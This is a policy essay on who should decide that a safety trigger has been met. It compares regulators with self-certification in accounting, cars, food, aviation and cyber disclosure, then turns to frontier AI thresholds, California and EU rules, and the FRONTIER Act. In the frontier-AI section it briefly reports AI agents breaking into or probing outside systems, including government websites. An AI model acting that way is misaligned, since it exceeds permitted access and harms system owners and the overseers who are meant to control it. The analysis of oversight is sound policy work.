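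A simpler way to judge an agency is to count its cases and decisions. *Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?* (Guidi, 2011) found that more independent competition authorities in the European Union investigated more cases and issued more decisions. Higher counts don't necessarily mean better regulation, because an authority with more cases may be catching more cartels, pursuing weaker cases, or failing to deter companies from forming cartels. Guidi became more sceptical after further research, and the summary of a later book by Guidi says that autonomy from governments "can hardly be associated with improved regulatory output".

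### Do outcomes improve?

*The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Guidi, 2015) found that the independence of competition authorities had no statistically significant effect on foreign investment or prices in 27 EU countries between 1993 and 2009. The study tested for these effects because a country should attract more foreign investment if investors trust its independent authority not to favour domestic companies, and prices should rise more slowly if companies expect the authority to punish cartels. Guidi scored each authority's independence from 0 to 1 using 34 indicators, and gave a country with no independent authority a 0.

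This is a fair test of the large claims some supporters make for independence, but it could easily miss a smaller effect. In the full model of investment, no other factor had a statistically significant effect either, including economic growth and interest rates. A method that can't detect the effect of growth on investment would probably miss the effect of an agency's legal status. Consumer prices are also a broad measure, because they depend on billions of transactions, few of which involve a cartel. Guidi accepts that the measures may be too broad, but replies that, if so, supporters have greatly overestimated the power of independence.

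Central banks should be easier to study, because most have a fairly clear goal and governments publish inflation figures every month. Ennser-Jedenastik, citing a 2010 meta-analysis by Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan, reports that inflation tends to be lower where central banks are more independent. But the size of the effect depends on which countries and years researchers include, and Hanretty and Koop describe the research on central banks as inconclusive. Countries whose voters particularly dislike inflation may also be more likely to create an independent bank, and might have had low inflation without one.

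Bank supervision is closer to a safety trigger, since a supervisor must sometimes decide that a bank is too weak to continue, and banking crises are rare and very costly. Hanretty and Koop cite a 2014 study by Jordana and Rosas as linking independent bank regulators with greater financial stability. But independence is not enough on its own. Gilardi and Maggetti give the example of Britain's Financial Services Authority, which had more than 2,500 staff and was independent on paper and in practice. Critics blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008, and the government decided to break up the agency.

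Researchers have also studied agencies that run public services rather than regulate companies. In *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending*, Cingolani and Fazekas (2019) examined public contracts in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom from 2006 to 2016. They found that moving work from ministries to semi-autonomous agencies improved value for money by an average of 2.8%, worth €1.7 billion over the decade. Older agencies accounted for most of the gain, while new ones barely improved. The two researchers called this a warning to governments that want quick results, according to the Hertie School, where Cingolani worked.

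Earlier studies that Cingolani and Fazekas review had mixed results. A comparison of 20 countries found that those with more agencies tended to perform worse, and a study of 44 agencies in South Korea found that freedom over staff and budgets reduced performance. An agency's freedom to manage itself is also different from its freedom to reach an unwelcome finding. It might buy computers more cheaply than a ministry would and still follow the minister's instructions when a trigger is close to being met.

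### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

According to the summary of Guidi's book, governments that lack credibility and a good reputation are the ones that grant regulators independence. This can hide a real benefit when researchers compare countries. Suppose independence adds 10 points to a regulator's performance. Countries whose regulators would otherwise score 40 grant independence to reassure investors, while countries whose regulators score 60 see no need. Researchers would then find that independent regulators score 50 and the others 60, and might conclude that independence does harm.

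The bias can also run the other way, because a well-governed country may have independent agencies and good results for the same underlying reasons. *Explaining and Assessing Independence*, Guidi's 2012 doctoral thesis, found that competition authorities were more independent in countries that had belonged to the European Union for longer. Those countries have also had longer to build courts, recruit economists and learn from one another. Hanretty and Koop adjusted their ratings study for each country's general quality of government and EU membership, but they could not adjust for every difference between countries.

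Governments also tend to adopt reforms together. Many set up an independent telecoms regulator while opening the market to competition, so either change could explain lower prices afterwards. Competition Policy International describes a similar problem in a study by the consultancy Lear, where countries with independent competition authorities often also had higher fines and stronger investigative powers. The study found signs that all three mattered, but couldn't reliably separate their effects.

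The main problem in judging whether independence improves safety regulation is a lack of evidence. The studies of agency heads and appointments include regulators of food, medicines and the environment, but not of nuclear power or offshore drilling. The two main studies of regulatory quality and outcomes cover only competition policy.

When disasters are rare, even a large benefit from independence would be hard to detect. Suppose independence halves the chance of a disaster under each regulator, from 1% to 0.5% a year. Researchers who followed 50 independent regulators and 50 others for 20 years could expect about five disasters in the first group and ten in the second. If independence made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise about 30% of the time. Counting near misses as well would help only if they predict disasters.

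### From everyday regulation to a single finding

A competition authority handles many cases every year, but a body that watches for a rare trigger may make only one determination that matters. This limits what we can learn about triggers from the research.

Averages can hide the cases where pressure is greatest. Suppose ministers leave an agency alone in 99 routine cases but pressure it in the hundredth, where its decision would close a large factory. The agency would look almost completely independent by most measures, but a costly safety trigger is much more like the hundredth case.

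None of the studies measures misses or false alarms directly, either. Guidi's early result might lead us to expect an independent body to find more triggers met, but the additional findings could be real dangers that others would miss or false alarms. Budget forecasts are a better guide here because anyone can later compare them with the actual deficit.

Experience is another difference. Agencies seem to become more independent and more effective as they get older, and those that decide cases every week can learn from their mistakes. A new body that faces its first important trigger within a year or two will have had little chance to mature or to learn from mistakes. Regular work, such as routine inspections or practice determinations on past cases, might help, though these studies didn't test that.

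The findings on appointments probably carry over best to bodies that decide whether a trigger has been met. When a body will make only one or two important determinations, choosing its head is an unusually good way for a government to influence the result. A single non-renewable term would remove the head's reason to please ministers to win reappointment, but it wouldn't affect the original choice. It is also unclear whether involving more politicians would help, since Ennser-Jedenastik found no sign that governments made fewer partisan appointments in countries where more parties and institutions could block a decision. Filling the post long before anyone knows whether the trigger will be met is more promising, because ministers then have less idea which candidate would give them the answer they want.

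## How self-determination with disclosure has performed

Research on regulators mostly compares more independent agencies with less independent ones, and offers little evidence on how either compares with firms that decide for themselves. Some evidence comes from five fields where US law leaves much of the decision to firms: company accounts, cars, food ingredients, aircraft and cyberattacks. The fields differ in whom a firm must tell and in what happens if it decides wrongly. Nobody designed them as experiments, so the comparisons are rough.

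### Small companies' financial controls

Listed companies in the United States must report every year whether their internal controls work. Internal controls are routines that keep mistakes and fraud out of the accounts, such as having one employee approve payments and another record them. Managers who find a serious flaw, called a material weakness, can't describe the controls as effective. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, most larger companies must also have their auditor examine the controls and publish an opinion, called an attestation. Smaller companies can rely on their managers' assessment alone, though an auditor still checks their accounts.

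According to GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, the main groups exempt from attestation are companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands, somewhat larger companies with annual revenue below $100 million, and, for up to five years, newly listed companies with revenue below $1.235 billion.

Making managers assess their own controls seems to have helped. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* looked at companies worth less than $150 million. When the smallest of them had to start publishing their managers' assessments, their risk of a material misstatement fell more than at slightly larger companies.

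But some companies with weak controls reported effective ones. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated how many did so and what it cost. According to a summary on the legal blog freewritings.law (2018), about 9.3% of exempt companies that reported effective controls had ineffective ones, and an auditor's attestation would have lowered that to 5.8%, correcting more than a third of the false reports.

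The exemption saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Ge and colleagues estimated that companies with undisclosed weaknesses lost $719 million in operating performance because they didn't fix them, and that a $935 million fall in these companies' market value was delayed. Both figures cover companies the researchers suspected of misreporting, since nobody can observe misreporting directly. The $935 million shouldn't be counted as a loss to society, because investors who sold before the fall gained at the expense of those who bought. But the $719 million alone is nearly twice the savings. The savings were spread across shareholders of every exempt company, but only shareholders of the few that misreported bore the losses.

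Later evidence is more favorable to the exemption, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) extended in 2020 to most companies with revenue below $100 million. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2019, updated 2024) compared companies below that line with others just above it and found no sign that the newly exempt companies had more material weaknesses or misstated their accounts more often. Companies might find fewer weaknesses once they stop paying an auditor to look for them, but that wouldn't explain why the study found no rise in misstatements. These companies may have kept the controls they built while auditors were still checking them, in which case the damage could take longer to appear.

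The outside check in this comparison is an auditor whom the company chooses and pays, and auditors often miss weak controls. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that later had to correct their accounts. Auditors had warned about the controls at 34% of these companies. At the rest, they had approved the controls and changed their opinion only after the problem became public. Companies exempt from attestation also did not always have worse accounts. Between 2014 and 2016, about 2.5% of the smaller exempt companies made a material correction each year, compared with 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that needed attestation. Newly listed companies had the highest rate, at 4%, perhaps because they were young and growing fast.

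For small companies, self-determination with disclosure works somewhat worse than a hired assessor and costs less. In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting many more companies from attestation. It estimated that another 26.7% of registered companies would no longer need it (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*). Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the plan, calculated that the number of companies with attestation would fall by 58%. GE Vernova, an energy company with $144 billion in publicly held shares, would become exempt because it has been listed separately for less than five years. We can learn little from the studies of small companies about what would happen at one this large.

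### Cars

A US carmaker certifies its own models as meeting federal safety standards and can sell them without prior approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars from dealers to test them, and can order recalls. In the European Union, a national authority must approve a model before anyone sells it. One country's approval is valid in all the others, so a carmaker can choose the authority it expects to be easiest to satisfy.

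US carmakers must also tell NHTSA within five working days once they determine that a car they have sold has a safety defect. In February 2014 General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its staff had known about the switch for about ten years. The company's own compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. General Motors paid a $35 million penalty for reporting late, then the legal maximum and about 0.02% of its annual revenue. The next year it paid $900 million to settle a criminal case.

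An outside body might not have done much better. NHTSA had received complaints and crash reports about these cars and considered opening an investigation in 2007 and 2010, but decided against it both times.

Volkswagen's diesel fraud was a failure of outside approval, though people often cite it as a failure of self-certification. Under US emissions rules, unlike US safety rules, a carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a car. Volkswagen had that certificate, and it had European approval too. Its software detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory test and turned the pollution controls up, then turned them down again on the road. Outside bodies on both continents approved the cars because they relied on a test that Volkswagen could predict.

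The fraud came to light through people who had no part in approving the cars. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagen diesels and drove them on ordinary roads. They reported in May 2014 that one had emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a software update. California's air regulator retested the cars, found that the update hadn't solved the problem, and threatened to withhold certificates for the next year's models. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted what it had done.

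Europe had about 8.5 million of the affected Volkswagen cars, compared with fewer than 600,000 in the United States. The European Commission's own scientists had reported by 2011 that diesels polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory, yet no national authority looked for cheating software. Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $14.7 billion in the United States, mostly on buying back or repairing cars, while German prosecutors fined it €1 billion in 2018. Who had made the original decision hardly mattered, and the United States did better because somebody retested the cars after sale and a regulator was willing to act on the results.

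The EU's reforms followed the same reasoning, keeping approval before sale but relying on it less. New models have had to pass an emissions test on the road since September 2017. Under a regulation that took effect in September 2020, national authorities must test a minimum number of cars already on the market, and the Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine a carmaker up to €30,000 per car.

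### Food ingredients

US food law allows self-determination without disclosure. A new food additive needs the FDA's approval, but since 1958 the law has exempted any substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). Congress had ingredients such as salt and vinegar in mind. A company may decide for itself that a new ingredient qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

Companies can voluntarily notify the FDA that they have judged an ingredient safe, and the agency publishes the notices it receives. But if the FDA's scientists raise difficult questions, a company can withdraw its notice and keep using the ingredient. Thomas Neltner and colleagues examined 451 of these notices in 2013, which covered only decisions that companies were willing to show the FDA. They found that the company's own employees, or consultants and panels chosen by the company or its consultants,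 had made every safety decision.

Nobody can calculate how often companies get these decisions wrong, because nobody has a list of the decisions. Errors only occasionally come to light. In 2022 almost 400 people reported falling ill, some with liver damage, after eating a frozen lendil dish from the company Daily Harvest. The suspected cause was tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA had never evaluated the flour, and in May 2024 it announced that it didn't have enough evidence to consider it safe. This error was relatively easy to notice because the victims became ill quickly after eating the same unusual product. An ingredient that slightly raised the risk of cancer over 20 years would probably escape notice.

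Neither telling the regulator nor requiring approval before sale solves that problem. Food companies used partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fats, for decades before researchers established that these fats caused heart disease. The FDA ruled in 2015 that the oils were no longer GRAS. The EU, which requires approval for additives, didn't limit trans fats across all its members until 2021, partly because its rules treated the oils as ordinary food.

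The US system may soon change. In March 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending secret GRAS decisions, as NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) reports. On August 11, 2026, the agency published a proposed rule that would make companies notify it of their GRAS conclusions and the basis for them, with seven exceptions. The public can comment until December 9, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026).

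Companies would still make the decision, and could sell an ingredient while the FDA reviewed the notice. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations* (2026), they could use a shorter form for ingredients already on the market and leave out the safety data at first. That form would be available for one year. Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole* (2026) says companies would have 18 months to comply once the rule took effect, so the earliest full notices are probably a couple of years away.

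The rule may not survive in court. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) notes doubts about whether Congress gave the FDA power to require these notices, and Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More* (2026) expects a serious legal challenge. Members of Congress have also introduced bills to reform the system, and passing one would avoid that problem. The FDA's proposal would move food ingredients from secret self-determination to something close to self-determination with disclosure. Its most useful effect might be the list of ingredients it produces, since scientists can't study an ingredient they don't know people are eating.

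### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the final say on certifying every new aircraft design, but manufacturers make many of the decisions. For decades, the FAA has let some of their employees make findings on its behalf. At Boeing, for example, these employees work for the company and represent the FAA at the same time.

The 737 MAX had new flight control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, but later extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Key people at the FAA didn't learn of the change. The software relied on a single sensor. When that sensor failed on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

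The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) presented an inquiry into the 737 MAX by the committee's Democratic majority staff. The inquiry blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds that competition from a new Airbus model put Boeing under pressure to cut costs and keep to its schedule.

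The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's full report describes a case in which information failed to reach the regulator. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the FAA did not. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived undue pressure from the company.

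In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the FAA had formal authority and Boeing had real authority. The public got neither an independent decision nor the published reasoning that self-determination with disclosure would have required from Boeing, yet the FAA certificate still reassured everyone else.

However, the FAA's own judgement was also poor once it had more information. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

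A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move a plane's controls without a pilot's command, and to update the agency when the design changes. The FAA must approve each employee who will act for it, and the law bars managers from pressuring these employees. The agency must also review new or unusual safety-critical features itself before it can delegate findings about them. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its programme for these employees, but that retaliation against them was still possible.

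The FAA still delegates, mainly because it has too few engineers to stop. After the crashes, the agency took over the final safety sign-off on each new MAX. In September 2025 it began sharing that job with Boeing, alternating weeks.

Boeing's punishment was late and uncertain. In January 2021 the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. A jury acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged, and a judge dismissed the case against the company in November 2025 at the government's request.

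### Cyberattacks on listed companies

The closest match to self-determination with disclosure is an SEC rule in force since December 18, 2023. When hackers break into a listed company, the company decides whether the incident is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would consider it important. If it is, the company has four business days to publish what happened and the likely effects. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the four days run from the company's decision, not from the attack. The rule forbids unreasonable delay in reaching that decision but sets no fixed deadline.

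At first companies seemed to report too much. The law firm Debevoise (2025) observed that many early filings under the new rule said the incident had no material effect. Companies that weren't sure may have preferred to report an incident unnecessarily than to be accused of hiding one. In May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use a different part of the form for incidents that weren't material or that they were still assessing, so that investors could distinguish these from material incidents.

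Most companies then moved to the voluntary route. By February 2025, 26 companies had reported a material incident, and *Cyber Disclosure* (2025) counted 28 that had filed voluntarily since the SEC's statement. By May 2026, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), 29 companies had reported a material incident, only three more than in February 2025, and 50 had filed voluntarily. Most of those that filed voluntarily never decided that the incident was material.

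These totals are consistent with two explanations. Few attacks may be serious enough to matter to a large company's investors, in which case the rule is working well. Or companies may have learned that a voluntary notice satisfies the press and their customers without the legal risk of calling an incident "material". We can't tell from the filings which is right, because the rule requires a company to publish only when it decides that an incident is material. Otherwise, it can keep both the incident and its reasons private. Criminals attacked many of the thousands of companies listed in those years, but readers don't know whether a company that filed nothing had anything to disclose, which is the problem Ronald Dye described.

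Outsiders sometimes learn of an incident that a company hasn't disclosed, because customers notice that a service is down, other laws require the company to tell people whose data was stolen, or the hackers boast about it. In November 2023 one gang complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, hadn't reported the attack, though the rule requiring such reports wasn't yet in force. Punishment has been modest. In October 2024 four technology companies paid a total of about $7 million to settle charges that they had played down earlier breaches, and a year later the SEC dropped its best-known case of this kind, against the software company SolarWinds.

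The trigger is also based on harm to investors, so it can miss serious harm to other people. In February 2024 an attack on a subsidiary of the health insurer UnitedHealth disrupted payments to hospitals and pharmacies across the United States and exposed the data of about 190 million people. UnitedHealth published a notice within days but said it had not determined that the attack was likely to affect its finances materially. The attack cost the company about $3 billion that year, less than 1% of its revenue.

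### When it works

Self-determination with disclosure did tolerably well for small companies' accounts. It did worse where companies had more to hide or outsiders had less to go on. The formula for when a hired assessor will be honest helps explain why, once it allows for errors that last for years. Suppose a company wrongly finds that a trigger has not been met, and gains *g* each year by not acting. Each year outsiders have a chance *q* of exposing the error, and the company then pays a penalty *R*. On average the error lasts 1/*q* years and earns the company *g*/*q*, so honesty pays only if

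*R* > *g* / *q*.

Suppose an error saves a company $2 million a year, and the company will face the $35 million penalty that General Motors paid if the error is exposed. If outsiders have a 50% chance of exposing it each year, the company gains about $4 million on average before it has to pay, so honesty is much cheaper. If the chance is 5%, the error lasts 20 years on average and the company gains $40 million, so the penalty no longer deters it. The public also suffers until the error is exposed. If the error does harm *h* each year and the annual chance of exposure is *q*, the total harm averages *h*/*q*, which is ten times as much in the second case as in the first.

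Five conditions for success follow from this and from the cases.

1. **Someone can check the facts later.** This raises *q*. Anyone with the right instruments can measure a car's exhaust again, and a company with false accounts usually has to correct them in the end. It is much harder to tell whether a food ingredient has caused a few extra cancers.
2. **Other people can contradict the company.** This also raises *q*, and it requires them to have evidence of their own. University researchers could rent a Volkswagen, but they couldn't run Boeing's simulator tests. Employees often have the evidence first, if the law protects them when they speak up.
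3. **False statements bring real punishment.** This raises *R*, up to what the company can pay. A penalty that arrives years later weighs less with managers who expect to have left by then.
4. **Errors recur and people can reverse them.** If many companies make similar decisions every year, regulators can learn how often they are wrong and tighten the rules. A reversible error keeps *h* low. Companies can correct their accounts and carmakers can repair cars, but nobody could reverse the MAX crashes.
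5. **The company's bias is small.** This means a low *g*, and it is the condition under which, by the variance and bias formula, better information makes a company the better judge. Admitting a weakness in its controls embarrasses a small company. Admitting that the MAX needed new software and more pilot training could have cost Boeing orders and months of delay.

The table applies these conditions to the five fields. The ratings are a judgement on the evidence above.

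| Field | Later checks | Others can contradict | Punishment | Errors recur and are reversible | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small companies' controls | Good | Fair; auditors still see the accounts | Fair | Mostly | Moderate |
| Car safety and emissions | Good | Good | Ranged from $35 million to billions | Cars yes, deaths no | Large |
| Food ingredients | Poor for slow harms | Poor, since many decisions are secret | Rare | Companies can withdraw the ingredient, often too late | Large |
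| Aircraft design | Mostly after a crash | Poor | Late and uncertain | No | Large |
| Cyberattacks | Fair | Fair | Modest | They recur, but nobody can recall stolen data | Moderate to large |

A government can change some of these conditions more easily than others. It can raise penalties, protect employees who speak up, pay for retests, and require companies to keep the evidence behind each decision. It could also make companies record every decision that a trigger has not been met, and give the record to a regulator if publishing it would help hackers or competitors. The regulator could examine a random sample of those decisions, which is the only way to estimate how many are misses.

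The case for having an outsider decide first is stronger when one wrong decision could kill hundreds of people, because a government can't undo the deaths. Congress took that view in 2020 when it told the FAA to review new safety-critical features before delegating their certification. But the outsider also has to be willing to act on what it learns. The FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, even though it had a forecast of more crashes.

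## Who decides that a frontier AI model has crossed a threshold

An American AI developer can release a model without outside approval, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval before it could sell the 737 MAX. The developer chooses its own danger thresholds, runs most of the tests, and decides whether the results cross a threshold and what to do if they do.

### Inside the companies

At Anthropic, the determination falls to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board can reverse their decision. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its real ones, so that tests give some warning before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches a real threshold,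 an internal committee reviews the case for its safety before release. (These rules come from Anthropic's framework of February 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.)

Developers usually publish a "system card" or "model card" with each major model, which summarizes the tests for the public and often names outside testers. The card sometimes comes too late to be useful. Google published its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after people had started using the model. In its 2026 framework, Anthropic also promises regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside reviewers who see a nearly complete version of the report and publish their opinion. These reviewers can disagree with Anthropic in public, but they can't change its decision.

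A company can change the rules it writes for itself. Anthropic had promised not to train or release models above a certain level of danger until the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it withdrew that promise, arguing that stopping alone while competitors continued would not make the world safer. OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. Both positions are defensible, but Kydland and Prescott would have predicted them, since the promises were easiest to make when the thresholds were far away.

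### Acting when in doubt

Developers have sometimes applied safeguards without deciding that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone with basic technical training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, so it tightened security around the model's weights and added filters to block dangerous answers. In July OpenAI applied similar safeguards to ChatGPT agent, while saying that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August Google DeepMind took precautions with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after early-warning tests suggested that it was approaching the threshold for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In February 2026 OpenAI took precautions with GPT-5.3-Codex because of concerns about hacking.

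These cases count against the prediction that a developer will always demand too much evidence. The companies acted at a fairly low probability, as the cut-off formula implies they should when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm. But they still put all four models on sale. The safeguards took engineering time and annoyed some users whose harmless questions the filters blocked, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product.

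OpenAI took a more expensive step when it paused training of its most capable models on September 25, 2026, and said three days later that it would not release its newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By then the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed outside systems, including US and Australian government websites. The New York Times reported that executives had earlier dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of testing, to keep releases on schedule. A developer will evidently bear a large cost once a problem is public, but a trigger is supposed to make it act before then.

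### What California and the EU leave to the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly leaves the decision to the developer but requires disclosure. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, and with each new model it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework, developers have some reason to commit to little or to write vaguely.

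An early dispute showed how much depends on the wording of a company's safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, as well as against misuse, once its hacking skills reached a certain level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. That may well have been its intention, but OpenAI was interpreting its own framework when it already had a model to sell.

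In September 2026 California added two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. Lau and colleagues say they set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. These systems should make it easier to tell a competent assessor from a poor one, but certification doesn't give an assessor the authority to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. A signatory defines its own levels of risk, states which it considers acceptable, and goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It sends its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory can't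 find qualified evaluators.

Unlike California, the EU has a public body that can intervene. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, restrict a model's sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, in which the better-informed party decides and someone else can intervene later. The arrangement works only if the Commission has enough staff to spot a bad determination and is willing to reverse it.

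### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would move part of the decision outside the company. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it in July. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted the committee to take it up that month, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

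If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so a new version could be quite different. OpenAI has backed the current version, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

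Under the text of July 22, the process would work like this:

1. The developer writes a safety framework, including its own thresholds, and decides whether each model crosses them and whether to release it. The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for frameworks.
2. Each year the developer hires an outside auditor to check whether it has followed its framework.
3. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, also hire an independent verification organization (IVO). This is a private assessor, licensed by the Commerce Department, that judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It reports to the department and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
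4. If the IVO finds inadequate safeguards and an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
5. The secretary decides whether to issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model.

The IVO has to make a large value judgement, because safeguards are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to produce $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes. An assessor who put the benefits at $40 billion would fail it on the same test results. Tucker would leave a choice like this to elected legislators, but the bill gives it to a private firm.

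The test also compares totals, so the developer in this example passes even if a further safeguard costing $1 billion would remove most of the risk. It would be better to ask whether each additional safeguard is worth its cost.

The bill doesn't require a developer to make the corrections an IVO recommends in its ordinary findings, though the department's regulations could. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do about them, and the IVO then gives its opinion of the plan. A developer that fails to reply or denies access faces fines of up to $1 million a day. Developers don't have to wait for an IVO's report before releasing a model.

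The emergency powers are much stronger. A provisional order can last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. But the secretary "may" issue an order and is never required to. The secretary also appoints a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who must give advice that the secretary can reject.

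If the secretary declined to act, others would have little power to step in. Emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, co-sponsor Scott Peters praises the bill's "clear, uniform" standards. Uniform rules would save developers from dealing with 50 legislatures, but they would also leave the public depending on one official.

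The secretary must publish the reasons for a final order and tell Congress about any order within three days. The bill requires nothing similar when the secretary receives a referral and does nothing, though state attorneys general who had asked for copies might learn of the referral. Overriding a referral by inaction would need no published reasons, time limit or vote, so it could fail all three tests for a justified override and still be lawful. Congress could fix this by requiring the secretary to answer every referral in writing within a week and send the answer to the relevant committees.

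### Licences, lawsuits and fees

The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it found that models the IVO had verified lacked acceptable safeguards. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives the IVO a reason to write down every concern it can think of.

Suppose a licence is worth $20 million, and the department has a 50% chance of discovering any real flaw that the IVO left out. If adding a warning costs the IVO $50,000 in extra work and irritation to its client, it will warn about any flaw that is more than 0.5% likely to be real, because the risk of losing its licence would otherwise cost it more than $50,000 on average. A report with 200 such warnings would protect the IVO, but an official might struggle to find the one that mattered. The department could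 require IVOs to give a probability for each concern, and later check how often they were right.

An IVO also has a reason to be lenient, because the developer chooses it. Probably fewer than ten companies meet the bill's size test, so losing one client could cost an IVO much of its income. A developer may tolerate many small warnings, but it will object to a finding that its main product is too dangerous to sell. We might therefore expect IVOs to raise many false alarms about small flaws and miss some of the largest ones.

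Lawsuits would do little to correct this. After a catastrophe, a licensed IVO would be immune from almost all claims over a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. If a cyberattack cost hospitals $2 billion but injured nobody, the hospitals would have no claim against the IVO, even if it had hidden what it knew. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but an IVO that was merely careless would risk little more than its licence.

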